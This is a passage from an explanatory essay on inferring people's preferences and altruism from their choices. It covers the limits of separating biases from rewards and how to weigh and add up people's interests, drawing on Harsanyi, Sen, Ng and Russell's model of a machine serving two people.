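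Another candidate is that irrelevant details shouldn't affect choices. The essay compares three situations in which someone's offer for a product might change. In the first, the person has just heard a random number. In the second, the seller has insulted or complimented them. In the third, the insult or compliment and the person's decision will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the change a bias in the first situation, perfectly rational in the third, and something in between in the second. These judgements depend on what people think a person can reasonably care about. A reader of the essay commented that someone who greatly enjoyed being influenced by random numbers might gladly pay for the experience.

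Shared judgement works well for Hugo, since nearly everyone would call it a mistake to treat a fair coin as having a 35% chance of landing heads. It works less well for risk aversion. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility curve fits both preferences, because under expected utility both choices depend on whether a 10% chance of getting $5 million instead of $1 million is worth an additional 1% chance of nothing.

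Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices in this problem were rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. So an observer who relied on shared judgement would get different answers about Iris depending on whom they asked, and perhaps on which arguments those people had just heard.

Assuming a specific form of irrationality gives a definite answer, but its accuracy depends on the assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers agents that are still learning how to get what they want. If the observer assumes only that the agent's mistakes become negligible on average over time, the agent's behaviour generally reveals at most its preferred action in each state. For a dictator, that would show which gift the person likes best but not how strongly they prefer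 it to the alternatives. If the observer assumes that the agent follows the Boltzmann model, the error in the inferred reward is bounded, and the bound depends on how often the agent visits each state. But a perfect Boltzmann agent must know exactly how good each action is, so an agent that is still learning can't fit the model perfectly.

Someone's bias can even help an observer who knows about it to infer their preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole. A rational agent would stay away from the hole whatever the rewards on the other side, so the observer learns nothing about those rewards from its choice. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Similarly, suppose someone can keep 5 dollars or give them up for a 10% chance that a stranger gets 20. A risk-neutral person who judges the odds correctly keeps the 5 dollars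 at any relative weight between 0 and 1. Someone who treats the 10% chance as 50% gives them up if their relative weight is above one half, so an observer who knows about this optimism can tell from the choice whether the weight is above or below one half.

### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because Gita's mirror image plans consistently too. They therefore also assumed either that the observer knows the person's reward function in some tasks or that the person's planner is close to optimal.

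Shah and colleagues tested the approach on simulated agents that moved around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged how likely a move was to go as intended. A neural network learned an agent's planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. They scored the inferred rewards by how much of the available reward an optimal planner would collect if it relied on them.

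The average score across all the agents was 90%. The same kind of network scored 80% when trained to assume Boltzmann behaviour and 67% when trained to assume optimal behaviour. When no rewards were known, a network that started as an optimal planner and then adjusted to the data scored 85% or 86%, depending on the training method. Without that starting point, it scored 3% or −4%, so the inferred rewards were practically worthless. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because without the starting point nothing favoured the true reward over its opposite.

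The results were less encouraging for agents that misjudged probabilities, as Hugo does. For these agents, learning the planner from known rewards never clearly beat the better of the two standard assumptions. The network was also an imprecise planner. When the agents misjudged probabilities but made no random errors, the network scored 82% or 87%, while an exact planning algorithm that ignored the bias scored 98% or 99%.

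Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works in many of these grids because the observer only has to find the most rewarding square. Measuring α is harder, because it requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. High scores in the grids are therefore only weak evidence that the method could recover an altruism weight.

With real people, the observer needs tasks in which the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, such as Witzig's number-comparison task, which revealed misperceptions that had looked like altruism. A similar test could expose Hugo's error. Suppose he can try to win 18 dollars with the coin or by drawing a ball from a bag in which four of the ten balls win. Finn, Gita and Iris choose the coin. Hugo chooses the bag if he judges its odds correctly. That choice shows that he underestimates the coin's odds, provided he doesn't simply enjoy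 drawing balls.

No such test can separate Finn from Iris, because the observer would have to know how much an extra dollar is worth to Iris in a gamble, which is what is in dispute. If the observer assumes that she wants only dollars, her caution is a mistake by definition.

Biases may also change from one task to the next. Shah and colleagues call their assumption of consistent planning very strong, because people may use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. Exley's participants treated risk to a charity much like risk to themselves until their own money was at stake. A planner learned from tasks without that conflict would not capture the change, and the observer would mistake it for a lower α.

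Rawat and Rust report that there is still relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality. They cite the study of tennis players as one exception. It treated the players' goal as known and attributed poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs.

### Evidence from inside the agent

Two agents that behave identically may work differently inside. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in the game. She may want to win the money, or to flatter Bob by letting him win it. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites in this situation.

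Suppose an observer could read the program that Alice follows. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if the chance is above 50%, so she seems to want the money. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if the chance is below 50%, so she seems to want Bob to have the money. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this inference works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a human brain have no names.

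Evidence of this kind could identify Hugo, if the observer found a step that turns a 50% chance into 35%. It would help less with Finn and Iris, who might both turn out to compute half the square root of 18 and compare it with the square root of 7. That computation doesn't show whether the square root is part of what they want or a distortion of it. In an online discussion, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help. Byrnes expected him to say that it would help only with a further rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

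### Doing without a reward function

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't need to separate the planner from the reward. A single utility function predicts both Finn and Iris perfectly. The separation matters to someone who wants to act on their behalf or judge how well off they are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems trained on people's comparisons between outputs. A reward function learned from them can produce useful behaviour, but it doesn't measure welfare without a further argument that it represents what people value.

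Other researchers question whether people have reward functions at all. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) explains behaviour as the completion of learned patterns, and argues that this is simpler than assuming people maximise a reward. It likens reward functions to the epicycles that Ptolemy added to make his model of the planets fit. One objection to reward-based theories is that they have to take rewards as given, although people's preferences often come from their surroundings, as tastes in music do.

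*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumptions that people approximately maximise expected utility, that a reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. It emphasises that people have limited time to think, hold values they can't always compare, and construct preferences as they go. If that is right, Ann may have no fixed α for an observer to find. Someone choosing for her between the gamble and the 7 and 1 would then need a different standard for what is good for her.

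## Using the weight to compare people and add up their interests

Suppose an observer has settled all these questions for Ann and knows that her α is one third. A charity might use that figure to judge whether she cares more about strangers than Bob does. A government might use it to combine her interests with other people's when it can't satisfy everyone. Both uses require information that the observer can't get from her choices.

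### What a relative weight of one half can mean

Doubling a whole utility function or adding a constant to it changes no choices. Choices also stay the same if we rescale the function for one person's payoff in a dictator's utility and adjust its weight to compensate. Ann's relative weight is 0.5, so her utility is 2√s + 0.5 × 2√o, where s is her own payoff and o is the recipient's. Doubling the function for the recipient's payoff and halving its weight gives 0.25 × 4√o, which equals the original term.

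Researchers avoid this ambiguity by using the same formula for both payoffs. If they also fix the unit of money, they can compare what different people would give up for a stranger, but they still can't tell how much each person cares about the stranger's welfare. Suppose Ann gives a stranger's dollar half the weight of her own. She may value the stranger's welfare half as much as her own and think a dollar does them equal good. She may value their welfare equally but think the stranger benefits half as much from a dollar. Or she may value the stranger's welfare only a fifth as much as her own but think the stranger, who is poorer, benefits two and a half times as much. Similarly, students may put a lower weight on others' payoffs than the general population does because they care less, or because they need the money more.

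A planner who wants to weigh one person's gain against another's loss must also compare their welfare directly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the difficulty in *Human Compatible* (2019). Alice might value a pinprick at −1 and a lollipop at +1, or a pinprick at −1,000 and a lollipop at +1,000. In both cases she would give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. The economist William Stanley Jevons concluded in 1871 that nobody could compare feelings across minds.

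Russell is less pessimistic and suspects that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors. He looks for evidence beyond choices. If Alice and Bob smile in the same way at a lollipop and their brains respond alike, he finds it odd to insist that one of them enjoys it a thousand times more. He also suggests measuring pleasures and pains against something everyone has in roughly equal amounts, such as time. This works only if five extra minutes in an airport lounge are about as bad for one person as for another.

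### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem that Harsanyi (1955) proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* concerns a planner who chooses for a fixed group of people. It makes three assumptions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The planner also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
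- If everyone considers two lotteries equally good, so does the planner.

The planner must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. If the planner also prefers any lottery that someone prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

A coin flip shows why the planner must add up people's utilities. Suppose the coin decides which of two people gets a utility of 10 and which gets 0. Each has an expected utility of 5, so both consider the flip as good as a sure outcome that gives each of them 5, and the planner must agree. A planner who follows expected utility also values the flip at the average of its two outcomes, so the sure outcome must be worth that average too. The same reasoning applies at other odds, and only a weighted sum satisfies it in every case. The planner therefore can't prefer the sure outcome for being more equal. If giving a concert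 ticket to either of two friends would be equally good, the planner also can't prefer to toss a coin for it.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 6 and 2, and another gives them 3 and 4. A planner who weights them equally chooses the first policy, by 8 to 7. A planner who gives the second person double weight chooses the second policy, by 11 to 10. Both planners satisfy all the theorem's assumptions. Requiring equal weights wouldn't determine the choice either, because doubling the second person's utilities has the same effect as doubling their weight, and it changes none of that person's choices. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who otherwise defends Harsanyi, accepts this criticism and says in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

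Russell adds that the theorem holds only if everyone agrees on the odds. Suppose Alice is sure it will rain and wants to see a film, while Bob is sure it will be sunny and wants to go to the beach. Both are happy with a plan to see the film if it rains and go to the beach if it doesn't, which favours whoever turns out to be right. When beliefs differ, the weight on each person's utility must therefore change over time, according to how well that person's beliefs match events.

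### Does utility for risk measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that a utility function describing someone's choices between gambles need not measure how well off they are. Suppose a planner can give two people $10 each, or give one of them $25 and the other $1. Both people gamble as if their utility were the square root of their money. If the planner weights these utilities equally, it prefers the equal division, which has a total of 6.32 rather than 6.

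If the square root measures welfare, as it does for Finn, the planner has maximised total welfare. If welfare rises in line with dollars, as it does for the needlessly timid Iris, the equal division gives a total of 20, although 26 was possible. The planner has then given priority to the worse-off person instead of maximising the total, as utilitarians recommend.

Harsanyi replied that Sen's planner would make all the same choices as a good utilitarian and merely refuse to call the utilities welfare, which he described as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but had good reason to. She argues that words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one exact scale before expected utility theory, so Harsanyi had no separate quantity to confuse with utility for risk. On her account the dispute is about words, and the planner in the example chooses the equal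 division under either description. But someone who thinks Iris makes a mistake when she gambles will want a planner to correct it, and that changes the choice.

Hosoya (2023) states the objection mathematically in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*. He compares utility for risk with utility that measures strength of preference, meaning whether one change is a bigger improvement for a person than another. Harsanyi's theorem has a counterpart for this second kind of utility. Hosoya proves that if the assumptions of both theorems hold, along with some technical conditions, the two kinds of utility must coincide for everyone. Since attitudes to risk and strength of preference seem unrelated, he concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks.

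### A recent proposal for fixing the weights

*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) fixes the weights by rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range. It considers only outcomes on the Pareto frontier, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Each person's best outcome on the frontier gets a utility of 1 and their worst gets 0. The planner then averages these rescaled utilities, which stay the same even if someone's original utilities are multiplied by a thousand.

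Gonczarowski and Segev prove that this is the only rule, apart from the choice of unit, that satisfies six axioms, which go beyond Harsanyi's assumptions. One addition, anonymity, requires that exchanging two people's preferences leave the planner's evaluation unchanged. Another, a form of independence from irrelevant alternatives, applies when the planner removes some options but each person's best outcome and worst outcome on the frontier stay as good as before. It requires that the differences in value between the remaining options stay the same.

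In effect, the rule treats the distance between each person's best and worst outcomes as equally important. Peitler and Schlag (2024) discuss a relevant case in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. Under one option, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options, each child's scale runs from the option that is worse for that child to the one that is better, so Gonczarowski and Segev's rule favours the extra toys by 4 to 1.

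Peitler and Schlag show that a planner can instead measure each person's range over all possible alternatives, including those not on offer. If the possibilities include the death of each of the other children, one toy is only a tiny part of each of those children's ranges, and the planner saves the fifth child. The weights then depend on which alternatives the planner decides to count as possible.

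Other scales are available. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) call people's utilities comparable when a single unit can measure all of them. They find that several units can qualify for the same group, and that different units generally lead to different social rankings. Choosing a unit therefore requires further economic or moral grounds.

A planner could also avoid comparing utilities. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, justify judging a price change by the median amount that consumers would pay for it. This requires no comparison of how strongly people feel, but it ignores how much the worst-affected people lose. In the example, it would consider only the median child, who gains a toy.

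### Counting concern for others twice

Even if the planner can compare welfare, adding up preferences causes a problem when people care about one another. Suppose A's preferences are A's own welfare plus half of B's, while B cares only about B. Adding their preferences gives

(w_A + 0.5·w_B) + w_B = w_A + 1.5·w_B

where w_A and w_B are their welfare. B's welfare counts once through B's preferences and half as much again through A's. If each person's welfare is the logarithm of their money and the planner has 10 dollars to divide, A gets 4 and B gets 6. Adding welfare alone would give them 5 each.

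The result depends on how the planner scales A's preferences. Suppose the planner writes them with weights that add up to 1, as two thirds of A's welfare plus one third of B's. A makes the same choices as before, but when the planner adds B's preferences, A now gets 3.33 dollars and B gets 6.67. An α of one third and a relative weight of 0.5 describe the same person but lead to different divisions if the planner simply adds the functions.

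Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, argues that such double counting is a mistake. In his example, person 2 puts a weight of 0.5 on the welfare of person 1, who is selfish:

| Option | Welfare of person 1 | Welfare of person 2 | Total welfare | Preference score of person 1 | Preference score of person 2 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
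| y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 11 |

A planner who adds up people's preferences instead of their welfare chooses y instead of x. Person 2 prefers x, by 8 to 5. Her concern for person 1 has therefore led the planner to choose an option she considers worse.

A planner who wants to remove A's altruism from the sum must know how large it is. Suppose the planner has A's preference scores, in which B's welfare has a weight of 0.5, but estimates that weight at 0.25. Subtracting the estimate leaves B's welfare with a total weight of 1.25, so A gets 4.44 dollars instead of the 5 that full removal would give. If the planner estimated the weight at 0.75, A would get 5.71 dollars.

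A wrong assumption about curvature can produce errors of this size. In a dictator game with a price of 1, A would give away 3.33 of 10 dollars. An experimenter who assumed a curvature coefficient of 2, when the true coefficient is 1, would infer a relative weight of 0.25 from that gift.

### Should a planner remove concern for others?

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished external preferences, which concern how many goods and opportunities other people get, from preferences about one's own share. One reason to exclude external preferences is that counting them makes a person's claims depend on their popularity. If ten friends each put a weight of 0.5 on someone's welfare, that person's welfare counts six times in the sum, while the welfare of someone without friends counts once. According to Ng, Harsanyi favoured excluding all external preferences, including altruistic ones. The political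 philosopher Robert Goodin called this general kind of filtering "laundering preferences".

Harsanyi left sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the social total because, he argued, goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else. This argument doesn't depend on double counting, so a planner could accept it and still count altruism.

Harsanyi's account of what people want gives a reason to include their concern for others when adding up their interests. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he says that parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children to be happy, and that their own pleasure in helping is secondary. He held that utility should represent what people would want if they were well informed, and well-informed people may still want good things for others. A planner who leaves out these wishes ignores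 part of what the person cares about.

Removing altruism from people's preferences can even produce a result that everyone opposes. Suppose a parent puts twice as much weight on a child's welfare as on their own, and the child is selfish. With logarithmic welfare and 10 dollars to divide, a planner who removes the parent's altruism gives each of them 5. Both would prefer that the parent get 3.33 and the child 6.67. Adding their full preferences instead gives the parent only 2.50, which is less than the parent wants to keep. Removing altruism creates this conflict whenever someone's relative weight is above 1. For A, whose weight is 0.5, any move away from the equal division would make either A or B worse off by their own standards.

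Ng would exclude only one part of what looks like altruism, the pure concern that leads people to help others even when doing so lowers their own welfare overall. He would still count the sadness people may feel when others suffer, because it lowers their own welfare. He imagines drawing lots to decide which of two people must die, one with no close friends and the other with many relatives who would grieve. Most people would hope that the second person survives, and counting the relatives' grief doesn't count anyone's welfare twice.

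To show that pure concern exists, Ng describes a choice between two buttons. One makes everyone happy, while the other makes you slightly happier still but everyone else miserable. You will forget the choice immediately, so guilt can't affect your welfare. Ng expects most people to accept the small loss in their own happiness and press the first button.

We can't tell from a person's gifts how much of their α comes from each source. The experiment with families who had suffered a fire could separate the pleasure of giving from concern for what the child received. But it couldn't separate people who feel happier when a child has more books from people who care without feeling happier, because both would respond to the child's total number of books, whoever paid for them. A planner who followed Ng would need other evidence about the giver's feelings.

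### A machine that serves two people

Russell considers the same problem for a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, which it learns from human behaviour. He describes the preferences of two people, Alice and Bob, as follows:

U_A = w_A + C_AB·w_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA·w_A

Here w_A and w_B are Alice's and Bob's intrinsic well-being, which includes warmth, food and safety. C_AB is how much Alice cares about Bob's well-being relative to her own, and C_BA is how much Bob cares about hers relative to his own. The machine maximises U_A + U_B without removing their care for each other from the sum.

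Suppose Alice is selfish, Bob's caring factor is 0.5, and well-being is the logarithm of money. If the machine has 10 dollars to divide, it gives Alice 6 and Bob 4. Russell accepts that kind people will typically end up with less well-being than selfish ones. He argues that Bob would be content, and would even resist a transfer from Alice to Bob, because Alice's well-being also makes Bob happy.

The model doesn't support that last claim. When the sum is at its highest, moving a cent from Alice to Bob barely changes it. Alice loses from the transfer because she is selfish, so Bob must gain. In the example, Bob would like to have 6.67 dollars. He would resist a transfer only if the machine had left him with nothing and he cared enough about Alice to prefer having nothing.

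Bob therefore has a reason to hide his kindness. If he behaved selfishly and the machine inferred that he was selfish, it would give him 5 dollars, and he would prefer that even after counting Alice's loss.

Russell also considers envy, which is unhappiness at having less than someone else, and pride, which is happiness at having more. If E is the strength of Alice's envy and P the strength of her pride, his formula becomes

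U_A = w_A + C_AB·w_B − E·(w_B − w_A) + P·(w_A − w_B)

= (1 + E + P)·w_A + (C_AB − E − P)·w_B

Envy and pride reduce the weight on Bob's well-being in the same way that malice would. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.6, and her envy and pride are both 0.1. Her utility is then 1.2·w_A + 0.4·w_B. If she instead had a caring factor of one third and no envy or pride, her utility would be w_A + 0.33·w_B. Russell says it is hard to tell two such people apart. Under his formula, their choices would never distinguish them, because one utility function is 1.2 times the other.

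A more realistic formula might apply envy only when Alice is behind and pride only when she is ahead. The machine could then infer one relative weight for each situation from her choices, but it would still have to find three unknowns from two numbers.

The difference matters if the machine ignores envy and pride but respects caring, an approach Russell considers. With 10 dollars to divide between Alice and a selfish Bob, it should give Alice 3.85 dollars if she is envious and 4.29 if she is milder. Russell is wary of ignoring envy and pride altogether, because they are widespread and may be essential to people's self-esteem.

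Russell's approach therefore requires the machine to identify each person's well-being on a common scale, how much they care about others, and how much envy and pride offset that care. For the common scale, he suggests starting with broad assumptions about how people differ and refining them through observation and neuroscience. Observing more of Alice's choices wouldn't help the machine identify her envy.
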